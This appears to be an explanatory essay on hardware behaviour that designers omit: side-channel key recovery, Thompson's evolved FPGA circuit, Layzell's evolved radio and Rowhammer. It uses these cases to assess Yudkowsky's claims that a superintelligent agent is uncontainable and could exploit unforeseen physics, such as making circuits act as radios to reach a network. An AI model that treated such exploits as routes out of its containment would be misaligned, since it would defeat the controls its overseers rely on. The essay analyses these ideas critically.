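# Unforeseen physical behaviour found by automated search and by security attackers, and what it implies for returns to intelligence

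## The argument and the terms it uses

Computer engineers design with simplified models that leave out some of what their hardware does. The omitted behaviour is usually harmless, but it has occasionally been exploited. Security researchers have recovered secret keys from a chip's radio emissions, and automated search programs have built working circuits out of electrical quirks that no designer would have relied on. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue from such cases that if physical devices have many uses their makers never listed, a more intelligent agent should find more of them, and greater intelligence should keep bringing gains well beyond the human level.

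### A logic gate on paper and in silicon

The gap between model and device exists even in the logic gate, the smallest working part of a computer. On a circuit diagram, an inverter is a triangle with a small circle at its tip. It has one input and one output and turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, so a table with two rows describes it completely.

In silicon the same inverter is a pair of transistors that connect an output wire either to the power supply, at a voltage $V_{DD}$, or to ground. The wire and whatever it feeds act as a small capacitor, a store of charge, of size $C$. Singh, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *From the Two-Capacitor Paradox to Electromagnetic Side-Channel Mitigation in Digital Circuits*, work through what happens when the output rises from 0 to 1. The supply spends twice the energy that the capacitor ends up holding:

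$$E_{\text{supply}} = \int V_{DD}\, i\, dt = C V_{DD}^2, \qquad E_{\text{stored}} = \int_0^{V_{DD}} C V\, dV = \tfrac{1}{2} C V_{DD}^2.$$

The other half leaves the circuit, partly as heat and partly as radio waves from the chip's metal tracks, which act as antennas. When the output falls back to 0, the stored half also leaves as heat and radio waves.

Better conductors do not reduce the loss, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}CV_{DD}^2$ whatever the resistance $R$ of the path. $R$ only affects how the loss divides between heat and radio waves. In the simplest circuit model, the radio share is $R_{\text{rad}}/(R+R_{\text{rad}})$, where $R_{\text{rad}}$, the radiation resistance, represents the power that escapes as waves. For a short current path of length $\ell$ and a signal of wavelength $\lambda$, it is roughly $80\pi^2(\ell/\lambda)^2$ ohms. A track one millimetre long that carries a 1 GHz signal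 (wavelength 30 centimetres) therefore has a radiation resistance of about 0.009 ohm. If the path resistance is 1,000 ohms, only about nine parts in a million of the lost energy leave as radio, so a designer has good reason to omit radiation from the circuit diagram.

Singh and colleagues describe a scanner that moves a magnetic probe over an 8-bit microcontroller while the chip encrypts data with AES-128, a standard cipher. An attacker can recover the key from the recordings. The best places to record were not always those with the strongest signal, because the chip was also doing work unrelated to encryption.

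The current that a gate draws also varies with its data. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both of its inputs, $a$ and $b$, are 1. Somebody who knows $b$ and measures the gate's average power can work out $a$. Suppose $b$ alternates between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 0, the output stays at 0 and the gate has nothing to charge. If $a$ is 1, the output follows $b$, and the supply must charge the output each time it rises. A gate draws a little leakage current even at rest. According to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), the total leakage has become substantial as chips have gained transistors.

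### What the diagram leaves out, and why

The diagram omits all this on purpose. It is a *design abstraction*, a simplified model that engineers use to reason about a device because the full physics is unmanageable. Agarwal (2007) teaches two rounds of simplification in *Circuits and Electronics*, an MIT lecture course. The first replaces Maxwell's equations, the general laws of electricity and magnetism, with components such as resistors that each have a single value. The second replaces the continuous range of voltages with two values. In his five-volt example, a sender must put out between 0 and 1 volt for a 0 and between 4 and 5 volts for a 1. A receiver must accept anything from 0 to 2 volts as a 0 and anything from 3 to 5 volts as a 1, so a volt of noise does no harm in either case. Agarwal calls the range between 2 and 3 volts a forbidden region and tells the students that the circuit's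 behaviour there is undefined.

In return, engineers get parts that they can combine freely. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) defines a digital part as one with digital inputs, digital outputs, a table that gives the output for every combination of inputs, and an upper bound on the time the output takes to settle. Connecting such parts without loops produces a larger part that meets the same four conditions, whatever its size, so people can design an enormous chip without thinking about individual transistors.

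The guarantee covers only those four conditions, which do not include power, heat or radio emission. The condition on time is only an upper bound, so a part that settles sooner for some inputs than for others still meets it. The MIT notes treat electrical coupling between neighbouring conductors as one of several sources of noise, which designers allow for in the voltage thresholds and can then ignore. The notes also warn that "the world is not inherently digital" and that engineers make it behave that way.

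Regulators know that computers radiate. Under the US Federal Communications Commission's *Definitions* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), a digital device is an "unintentional radiator", which means it generates radio-frequency energy for its own use but is not intended to emit any. The eCFR's *Radiated emission limits* caps the field of a home computer, measured three metres away, at 100 microvolts per metre for frequencies from 30 to 88 MHz, and allows stronger fields at higher frequencies. These limits protect radio reception, and a machine that meets them can still give off a faint field that varies with the data inside it.

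### Affordances, unforeseen effects and unforeseen uses

The psychologist Gibson coined the noun *affordance* in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, to mean what an environment offers an animal, good or bad. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum, and none of these uses excludes the others. Affordances are relative to the user, so a ledge at the right height for an adult to sit on may not be a seat for a child. *Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) applied the idea to computer interfaces. Gaver stressed that an affordance exists whether or not anybody perceives it, so a pit covered with brush still affords falling. He called an affordance hidden when nothing visible reveals it, and false when appearances suggest a use that is not there.

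For hardware, an affordance can be defined without the psychology, as a use that a system permits, whether or not its designer intended it. A microcontroller affords encryption, but it also affords the theft of its key by somebody with a probe, an amplifier and enough time next to the chip. Gibson's point about the user still applies, because equipment and access can make an affordance available as much as cleverness can.

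Designers can miss an affordance in two ways. They may not know that the device behaves in a certain way, in which case the behaviour is an *unforeseen effect*. Or specialists may know the behaviour well but nobody has worked out that it can be exploited, in which case it is an *unforeseen use*.

Reading cryptographic keys from a chip's power consumption is an unforeseen use. Circuit engineers already knew that a chip's power draw varies with the activity of its transistors. Yet *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) explains that designers of cryptographic devices traditionally assumed their devices exposed nothing beyond the specified inputs and outputs. As far as is publicly known, nobody noticed for a long time that the variation in power draw undermined this assumption.

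This difference affects what a case can show about intelligence. In principle, someone could have found an unforeseen use by thinking harder about what the field already knew. An unforeseen effect has to be observed first, through an experiment, an accident or a search that happens to try the right thing. Reasoning from the old model would not have predicted it, though it might have suggested where to look. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a chip physicist may know things that an operating system developer does not. The best available test is probably whether specialists had described the behaviour in print before anyone exploited it.

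### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

Most of the vocabulary for the larger argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI. He calls a domain *rich*, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its search space is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies ourselves, and its known mechanics do not let us easily rule out with certainty that an event could happen or that some strategy could achieve a goal. A large search space is not enough by itself. Chess is too large to search completely, but its rules make it easy to prove that a bishop never leaves the squares of its own colour.

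Yudkowsky arranges his examples on a spectrum that runs from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as pure logic, through tic-tac-toe in the real world, to the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole. Physical tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go because a physical player has more options. His list of ways to win a real chess game includes bribing the opponent, moving pieces while nobody is looking, and forcing badly designed circuits to behave as a radio to get onto a wireless network. Similarly, an inverter on paper is a table with two rows, about as narrow as a domain can be, but no short list covers everything a physical inverter can do. Yudkowsky's notes on rich domains also include a hardware example, an evolutionary algorithm that used transistors to form a radio.

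Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Within the game, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might play. But it is easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock the pieces over.

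An agent's strategies usually surprise us because it is more skilled than we are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, could play at least as well by making those moves. But Yudkowsky allows that in a rich domain, an agent less competent than us overall may also surprise us by searching a region that people handle badly. This second cause matters for the hardware cases, and he thinks it explains most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things. If so, a surprising result is weak evidence that whatever found it was intelligent.

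*Strong cognitive uncontainability* is a stricter condition, in which the agent uses facts that we lack to form strategies that we would not recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand running cool river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, however carefully drawn. *Strong uncontainability*, a longer treatment of the idea, lists some of the missing facts, including the relation between pressure and temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

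Unforeseen uses correspond to the ordinary form of uncontainability, and unforeseen effects to the strong form. An engineer who is told how to read a cryptographic key from a chip's supply current can understand why the method works from facts she learned as a student. If the method relied on an unforeseen effect, she would be like the eleventh-century householder, unable to tell from the drawing why it should work.

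The main argument in *strong uncontainability* for expecting a lot of strong uncontainability from a very advanced AI is an induction from history. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although they were the same species, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. But people understand some domains thoroughly. Chemists, for example, know the rules of chemistry, and the molecular dynamics behind them, well enough to deny that even an arbitrarily smart agent could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

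The induction supports a claim about the value of knowledge better than a claim about intelligence. People in the twentieth century were no more intelligent as a species than people in the tenth, but they had a thousand more years of experiments and records to draw on. The air conditioner therefore bears on intelligence only if a more intelligent agent could acquire that knowledge much faster than people did, or infer it from what was already known. The example will persuade readers who believe this, but not those who think that discovering new physical facts depends mostly on running experiments.

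Yudkowsky's general thesis is that almost all real-world problems occupy rich domains, or could do so for all we know, because most things in the world entangle with many others. Since "almost all" is vague, he restates the thesis as a rule that we should assign at least a 1/3 probability of cognitive uncontainability to every superintelligence with options more complicated than those of a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. Such an oracle would only report whether a statement follows from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of mathematics. He stipulates the 1/3 minimum to make the claim definite and does not derive it from a record of cases. The rule also concerns only whether we could foresee what an agent might do, and an agent could surprise us constantly while gaining very little by it.

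### From surprises to returns

*Returns to intelligence* are how much more an agent can achieve for each further increase in its cognitive ability. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats a special case, the returns on cognitive reinvestment, as the key issue in I. J. Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still. In that case the thing that intelligence buys is more intelligence. The hardware cases bear on the broader notion, through an argument in three steps:

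1. Physical systems contain exploitable regularities that their designers did not list.
2. More intelligence finds more of them.
3. What it finds is worth enough to keep returns high.

The steps can hold or fail separately, and they need different evidence. One well-documented case establishes the first step for the device involved, and the inverter comes close to doing so without an attacker. It remains open whether such regularities are common, and whether they persist in devices whose designers have looked for them.

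The second step could be false even if the first is true in every case. If a mindless search through thousands of variants, or a patient technician with a better probe, finds as many regularities as a brilliant theorist, then success depends on the number of trials or the quality of the equipment rather than intelligence. A proper test would compare searchers of different ability working on the same hardware with the same budget, but published exploits seldom include that comparison. Unforeseen uses are the more promising evidence here, because someone could have found them by thinking.

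The third step depends on what it takes to exploit a discovery and on how other people respond. To take a key with a magnetic probe, an attacker has to get the probe to the chip, and anyone who can do that may have simpler options. Designers can also shrink a known affordance. Singh and colleagues propose charging gates more slowly, which in their analysis makes the radiated energy fall as the inverse square of the charging time, though they have yet to build it in hardware. A discovery's value may also have little to do with how it was made. A blind search can find something very valuable without giving us evidence about what the next increment of intelligence would earn. And because researchers publish successful attempts far more often than failed ones, a collection of striking cases will tend to overstate the yield of an average attempt.

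## Circuits evolved on real chips

At the University of Sussex, Adrian Thompson ran one of the best-known blind searches through the physical behaviour of hardware. He wanted to see what an automatic search would build if it were not restricted to the digital abstraction. He used intrinsic evolution, in which a program breeds candidate designs and tests each one on a physical device instead of in a simulator. The search ran for two to three weeks on a desktop PC. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the resulting circuit, which tells a low tone from a high one without any of the parts engineers normally use to measure time.

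### The chip, the task and the search

The device was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose logic and wiring a user can change by writing bits into on-chip memory. It has 64 × 64 identical cells, each linked to its neighbours on four sides. A cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, or use a third input to select between the other two. Each of its four outputs carries either the cell's result or a signal arriving from one of the other sides, so a cell can compute and pass on a signal at the same time. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner, with one input and one output at fixed positions, and set the unused cells to produce a constant value.

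Eighteen bits describe each cell. Eight choose the sources of its four outputs, six choose which neighbours feed its function, and four choose the function. The hundred cells need 1,800 bits, so there are $2^{1800}$ possible configurations, a number with 542 digits. None of them can damage the chip, because its internal connections all run one way and two outputs can never be connected to each other. The program could therefore try any string of bits without checking whether it made sense as a circuit.

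The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally with an output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting the ticks between one peak and the next. A resistor and a capacitor would also work, because the time the capacitor takes to charge gives a reference interval. Thompson supplied neither a clock nor these components. Each cell passes a signal on in less than five billionths of a second, while the two waves repeat every thousandth and every ten-thousandth of a second. The circuit had to tell apart intervals tens of thousands of times longer than the reaction time of its parts, and many people thought that a hundred cells could not do it.

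The search program was a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding, and it contained no rules about electronics. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits and measured how well each one performed on the chip. To make the next generation, it copied the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places with offspring. Better strings were more likely to become parents, and the best had twice as many offspring as the median on average. With a probability of 0.7, the program cut two parent strings at the same point and joined the front of one to the back of the other. It then flipped an average of 2.7 random bits per string.

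Each test began with a reset to clear anything left over from the previous candidate. The equipment then played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, while an analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If $i_t$ is the integrator's reading at the end of burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, the score was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|.$$

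A circuit scores well if its average output differs strongly between the two tones. Because the score uses an absolute value, either tone may produce the higher output. Thompson tuned the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, which differ by less than one per cent, so that a circuit that merely passed its input to its output would score zero. With both constants set to 1, small frequency effects in the integrator gave these circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. Earlier experiments scored only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, and they also failed, because slight improvements did not change the score. Thompson used his knowledge of electronics to design the score, although the search itself used none.

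The tests took about fourteen and a half days in total. Each one lasted five seconds, made up of ten half-second bursts, and 50 strings over 5,000 generations required 250,000 tests. This agrees with the two to three weeks that Thompson reports for the whole experiment. Selection, breeding and loading the chip took negligible time by comparison. The circuit reached its final form at around generation 4,100, after some 205,000 tests and twelve days. Thompson was busy with a different project throughout and counts the human time as nil, though that leaves out the earlier failures and the work on the score.

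### From copying the input to telling the tones apart

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed how the best circuit changed over the generations. In the random first generation it held 5 volts whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220 the best circuit was roughly copying its input, with a fast ripple on the high half of the wave. The ripple was too fast for the chip to be switching between logic levels, so it consisted of small oscillations just under the normal voltage for a 1. By generation 1,100 the output stayed almost perfectly at 5 volts for the low tone and still copied the high one. By generation 1,400 it had lost this neat behaviour and was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with strange-looking waveforms. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer".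 By generation 2,800 the two tones had swapped roles, which did not lower the score because it used an absolute value. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and the output did not visibly change over the next thousand generations.

These waveforms are possible because a logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly. A small change at the input normally drives the output to one of its two extremes, and designers follow rules that keep it there. The MIT rule for combining digital parts holds only for parts connected without loops. Designs with loops need further rules, usually including a clock that gives every gate time to settle before its inputs change again. Thompson's program was not bound by these rules, so it could test arrangements that conventional designers exclude because the digital model stops describing them. The final circuit contains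 many feedback loops and has no recognisable modules.

### Which cells mattered

To find out how much of the corner the circuit used, Thompson first traced every path of wires and gates that could lead to the output and discarded the rest, which left about half the cells and wires. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its function output to a constant 0 or 1 and repeated the test for longer than the original five seconds. The program released the cell if performance fell and left it clamped otherwise, then tried another. This didn't work for some cells in the top-left corner, because clamping any one of them made too small a difference to detect, even though clamping them all had a noticeable effect. For these he watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

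The working part of the circuit had 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path through which they could influence the output, yet Thompson could not clamp them without harming the circuit's performance. Clamping one of these cells in the top-left corner introduced occasional unwanted pulses or a small delay before the output switched. Clamping one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, although no neighbour used that cell's function output as an input. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

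Popular accounts have made this odder than it was. Davidson (1997), in the *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, reported 32 essential cells and another five with no connection to the output, and wrote that the circuit stopped working if Thompson disconnected those five. The widely repeated figure of 37 cells is probably the sum of those two numbers. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives 37 as the number of gates in use, and adds that disabling any one of the five left the chip unable to tell the tones apart. Thompson's own count is 32, which appears to include the grey cells. He held the grey cells' outputs constant rather than disconnecting them or cutting their power, and he reports severe damage for only one.

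The circuit's saving in components is also an estimate, because no engineer tried the same task on the same hundred cells under the same restrictions. Davidson wrote that the circuit had fewer than a tenth of the components a human designer would have used. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim a significant saving in silicon, but he conceded that such assertions are "always open to attack from genius designers". The circuit also works over a narrower range of operating conditions than any commercial chip would.

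### Heat, place and portability

The corner of the chip was at 31 °C, give or take five degrees, during the search. At that temperature the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for every input above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for every input below 1.6 kHz, so it had a considerable margin around the two tones it had evolved on. Between those limits the output flickered and was low for more of the time as the frequency fell.

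Temperature shifted this whole response up or down in frequency, because the circuit's only time reference was the natural speed of its components, which depends on temperature. Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the high tone dropped to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and the output for the low tone jumped to 5 volts when it was cold. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which the search had tested it.

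Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The string that had been best in the original corner lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another came within 0.1 per cent of perfect. After 100 more generations the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved it back, the previous best string again did worse and another did perfectly. The population therefore varied enough to adapt to a different part of the chip.

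The 1996 experiment used only one chip. As the next step, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate manufacturing batches, held at different temperatures and run over a range of supply voltages. A candidate would have to work on all of them. He expected this to make a general solution easier for the search to produce than a specialised one, but said that success was uncertain. He continued the work in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), and then with his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Later researchers at Sussex evolved circuits that worked in several areas of an array of configurable transistors, which supports the idea that a search will produce portable designs if the tests require them.

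Outside Sussex, direct evolution of an FPGA's configuration bits largely lapsed because manufacturers did not document the formats of their newer chips. Open-source tools have made it practical again. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports that a replication of the tone experiment on a Lattice iCE40, a current commercial part, also produced a working discriminator. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved two other analogue circuits, one to maximise an amplitude and one to produce pulses, and examined how changes in temperature and position affected them. Thompson's result was therefore not peculiar to one early chip, although the exact configuration of his circuit depended on the chip it evolved on.

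### How the circuit measured time

In 1996 nobody knew how the circuit worked. Thompson and Layzell later analysed it as far as they could and found something stranger than Thompson's first guess, which was that the circuit used loops in which delayed copies of the input interfered with the original.

A 1 kHz square wave is high for about 500 microseconds at a time and a 10 kHz wave for about 50. Whenever the input went high, a cascade of gates forced the loops in most of the circuit into fixed states within about 20 nanoseconds. Another loop, which supplies the circuit's output, also stayed constant. Nothing more happened until the input fell, and the output then settled at the right value within 200 nanoseconds. The circuit was responding to the length of a pulse that had already ended, even though it had apparently been inactive for almost all of that pulse.

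The two researchers looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They brought signals from each loop out to a pin and saw no changes. A detector they built from two spare cells to catch very brief stray pulses found none. A computer simulation never reproduced the discrimination, however they varied the delays and stray capacitances, and neither did a copy of the circuit made from separate small chips. The configuration also performed worse on a second chip of the same type.

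Their best guess was that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. This would set the starting conditions for a burst of oscillation when the input fell, and the rest of the circuit turned the difference between two such bursts into a steady voltage. They understood this last step well enough to simulate it. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, similarly describe a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, that changed the delays along internal signal paths depending on the input frequency. The grey cells lay on or next to the paths where delays were critical, and altering those delays in simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells.

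Whether this counts as an unforeseen effect depends on how specifically it is described. Chip designers have always known about stray capacitance and coupling between neighbouring conductors. But nobody had described a way for an idle XC6216 to retain the length of a pulse, and even with the working circuit, two specialists could narrow down the cause only by elimination. It would have been hard to arrive at this design by thinking harder about the data sheet. Of the evolved circuits, this one comes closest to showing a true unforeseen effect, which the search found by testing circuits on the chip.

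### A gate that needed the oscilloscope

The FPGA made this kind of investigation difficult, because test equipment cannot reach its internal cells. Layzell built an alternative, described in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998). It is a board with a triangular grid of electronic switches. The experimenter plugs transistors or other parts into the board, and a computer opens and closes the switches to wire them together in any combination. The experimenter can probe the connections between parts and swap any component for another.

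Layzell first tried to evolve an inverter, or NOT gate. One run produced a gate that looked nearly perfect on the oscilloscope, but it made no use of the 0-volt line, so in principle it should not have worked. Its only path to 0 volts ran through the oscilloscope, and it stopped working when he unplugged the instrument. The result did not depend on the particular transistors, since he could replace them with others of the same kind and get almost identical scores.

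Layzell's other gates show that evolved circuits can use more transistors than the task requires. An ordinary inverter needs one transistor. Given ten, a search with a different way of encoding the connections produced an inverter that used eight and failed if he removed any one, yet worked no better than the simpler version. Whichever transistor he removed, when he retested the whole final population, at least one other member still scored above 75 per cent of the maximum. As with Thompson's change of region, the population could tolerate the change even though its best member could not.

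### The evolved radio

The circuit that later became known as the evolved radio came out of an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Designers usually set an oscillator's speed with a resistor and a capacitor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator without capacitors. He gave the search ten transistors on the motherboard and a target of 25 kHz.

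Transistors connected at random are extremely unlikely to oscillate. In preliminary runs, which rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of true oscillation, Layzell found that the search had nothing to build on. He therefore decided to reward output amplitude even when the output was just noise. As Bird and Layzell give it, the score was

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\right) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz},\\[1ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz}.\end{cases}$$

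Here $a$ is the amplitude of the output and $f$ its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, and $k$ is a constant of the measuring equipment. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady signal. Layzell foresaw that circuits might pick up a signal from their surroundings, and he chose the 60 Hz cut-off to exclude the one he expected, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

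Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and that its frequency wandered rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of a measurement to score well. All working computers emit such signals, which is why regulators limit their strength.

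To pick up a weak radio signal, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current from it. The metal tracks on the motherboard's printed circuit served as the aerial, and they connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The researchers confirmed the high resistance when they noticed that bringing a hand near many of the non-oscillating circuits raised the output voltage, which fell again if the person touched an earthed object. A later paper by the same group appeared to credit the experimenters with this arrangement because an editor had changed a sentence, and the journal printed a correction saying that the circuits had achieved it.

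The circuit amplified signals from computers, but it could not choose a station or decode a message, and it transmitted nothing. Yudkowsky's chess player, who turns a circuit into a radio to get onto a wireless network, would need much more than this. However, security researchers have since deliberately made embedded devices act as radio receivers.

The explanation would also not puzzle an electronics engineer. Any circuit-board track can act as an aerial, and sensitive amplifiers pick up unwanted interference. The radio was an unforeseen use of well-known physics, and it owed a lot to how the circuits were scored. Layzell rewarded amplitude whatever its source, so a circuit could earn points by amplifying a signal from elsewhere, even though this did not achieve what the score was meant to reward.

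Other circuits depended on their surroundings in ways that were harder to spot. Some oscillators worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench, despite the laboratory's good power supplies and extensive filtering. Once reloaded, such a circuit worked with the iron on or off. But it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order, which suggested that it relied on initial charge left by one particular sequence. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed an oscillator's frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Layzell never fully explained how the genuine oscillators kept time either, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected failed to oscillate.

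### Pask's ear

Bird and Layzell knew of one earlier device that had similarly built its own sensors. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated assemblies of small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. When current flowed between the electrodes, iron threads grew along the paths where it was strongest. The threads conducted better than the solution and so drew more current, while threads without current tended to dissolve. Because Pask limited the total current, the threads competed for it.

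A user could watch the assembly through electrodes wired to an output device and reward it by raising the current limit. The extra current gave the threads more capacity to grow but did not specify their shape. Thread growth is sensitive to vibration, temperature, chemistry and magnetic fields, so any of these could become an input if it affected whether the reward arrived. Pask trained one assembly in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He grew others that responded to magnetism and to differences in acidity.

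The ear resembles Thompson's discriminator in its task and the radio in its material openness, but it used no population or genetic algorithm. A person supplied the reward, and a single physical system adjusted itself in response. The ear is therefore a precedent, decades before reconfigurable chips, for searching through the behaviour of matter. It is a much weaker precedent for automation, because Pask or someone else had to watch the dish and decide what counted as success.

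### Could a simulator have found these circuits?

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced the evolved radio. To simulate a sensor, a programmer has to specify how each environmental stimulus changes its state and, to keep the computation manageable, leave out everything that seems irrelevant. These choices fix the possible interactions between the device and its surroundings before the search begins. Nobody simulating an oscillator would have included the radio emissions of the PCs on the next bench, so no simulated circuit could have used them.

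*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, describes the difference using terms from the theorist Peter Cariani. Some adaptive systems only recombine elements that their designer specified, as one makes new words from a fixed alphabet. Others add new elements, as if adding letters to the alphabet. The paper places the radio and Pask's ear in the second group and attributes this to physical properties they share. Both operated in the real world, and their components had no fixed roles and were sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. The paper acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether a purely computational process could ever add elements of its own.

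The radio involves nothing outside classical electromagnetism, and a sufficiently complete simulation of the room, including its PCs and the motherboard's copper tracks, should in principle yield the same circuit. Layzell's oscilloscope gate worked in simulation once he included the oscilloscope as a simple resistance. The argument is therefore about which parts of known physics a modeller thinks to include and has the computing power to simulate. Thompson's discriminator makes a stronger case, because the researchers knew which circuit to simulate and tried many variations, but still could not reproduce it.

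Evolving circuits on hardware can also be faster than simulating them. Layzell points out that modelling even a small part of semiconductor physics takes so much computing power that it slows evolution badly, whereas his motherboard could be reconfigured as a new circuit in under a millisecond. He adds that standard circuit simulators assume conventional uses of components, so a design that does something unconventional in simulation is unlikely to work in hardware. For robots, simulation is often more practical. Bird and colleagues note that physical tests usually need constant supervision, while a program can run unattended for weeks.

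Searches in simulators also produce surprises. Before the FPGA experiment, Thompson had evolved a slow oscillator in a simulation of 100 gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. According to Layzell, it ran at 4 kHz, about five orders of magnitude slower than its gates, by combining two closely matched fast oscillations that beat against each other, as two almost identical musical notes do. John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, evolved a simulated filter that divides a signal between the two drivers of a loudspeaker. An engineer would normally design the two halves separately, but Koza's filter had many connections between them. Both designs were unorthodox, but the people who examined them could trace everything to rules already in the simulator. Thompson's physical circuit was harder to explain in this way.

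An ambitious recent example of the simulated approach comes from gravitational-wave astronomy, where detectors bounce laser light between distant mirrors to measure tiny stretches of space. In 2025 Mario Krenn and colleagues published detector designs that a computer had found by searching through arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts in a simulator. They calculated that the best designs would increase the volume of the universe in which a detector could observe some kinds of event by up to fifty times. Some used arrangements that specialists had not considered, and the researchers could study the designs afterwards for physical ideas to reuse. The performance figures are predictions from modelled optics and noise, and the search could not have found any helpful property of real equipment that the simulator omitted.

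Other groups have taken intrinsic evolution beyond circuits. In 2004 Simon Harding and Julian Miller evolved a tone discriminator in the liquid crystal of a display panel. In 2015 researchers in the Netherlands used a genetic algorithm to produce logic gates in a disordered cluster of gold nanoparticles, at temperatures close to absolute zero, by adjusting the voltages on the surrounding electrodes. In 2020 a related group did something similar with a network of dopant atoms, the impurities that give silicon its useful electrical properties, and used it to help classify handwritten digits. New Electronics' *Programmable matter could make evolutionary hardware a reality* describes a mixture containing carbon nanotubes that works similarly. Training picks out conducting paths that already exist in the material, without moving the nanotubes, and which paths conduct well seems to depend on the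 strength of the applied field.

These materials are an intermediate case between Thompson's chip and Krenn's simulator. The experimenters don't know where every nanotube or dopant atom lies, so they cannot simulate a particular sample in detail and have to run the search on the sample itself. But they chose the materials because they expected complicated electrical behaviour and wanted to use it, so they knew the general kind of effect in advance, though not its arrangement in any one sample. In the radio experiment, by contrast, the engineers had a complete diagram of the motherboard, and the useful signal came from a machine that nobody had thought of as part of the experiment.

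## Flipping memory bits by repeated access (Rowhammer)

Rowhammer appeared in ordinary computer memory, which manufacturers had designed, tested and sold under the digital rules that Thompson and Layzell deliberately let their searches ignore. A program can change another program's data just by reading its own many thousands of times in quick succession. Kim, Daly and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel published the first detailed study of the problem, *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), and expected that somebody could turn it into an attack.

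### How opening one row disturbs the next

A computer's main memory is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). It stores each bit in a cell made of a transistor and a capacitor, which is either charged or empty. The cells form a grid. A horizontal wire called a wordline controls all the transistors in a row, and vertical wires called bitlines connect the cells in each column.

To read a bit, the chip opens, or activates, the whole row that contains it. It raises the voltage on the row's wordline, which switches on the row's transistors and lets the charge flow along the bitlines into a set of amplifiers, the row buffer. This destroys the stored data, so the amplifiers immediately write it back. The chip must then lower the wordline's voltage to close the row before it can open another row in the same bank (a block of rows that share one buffer). A chip can activate the same row about once every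 50 nanoseconds.

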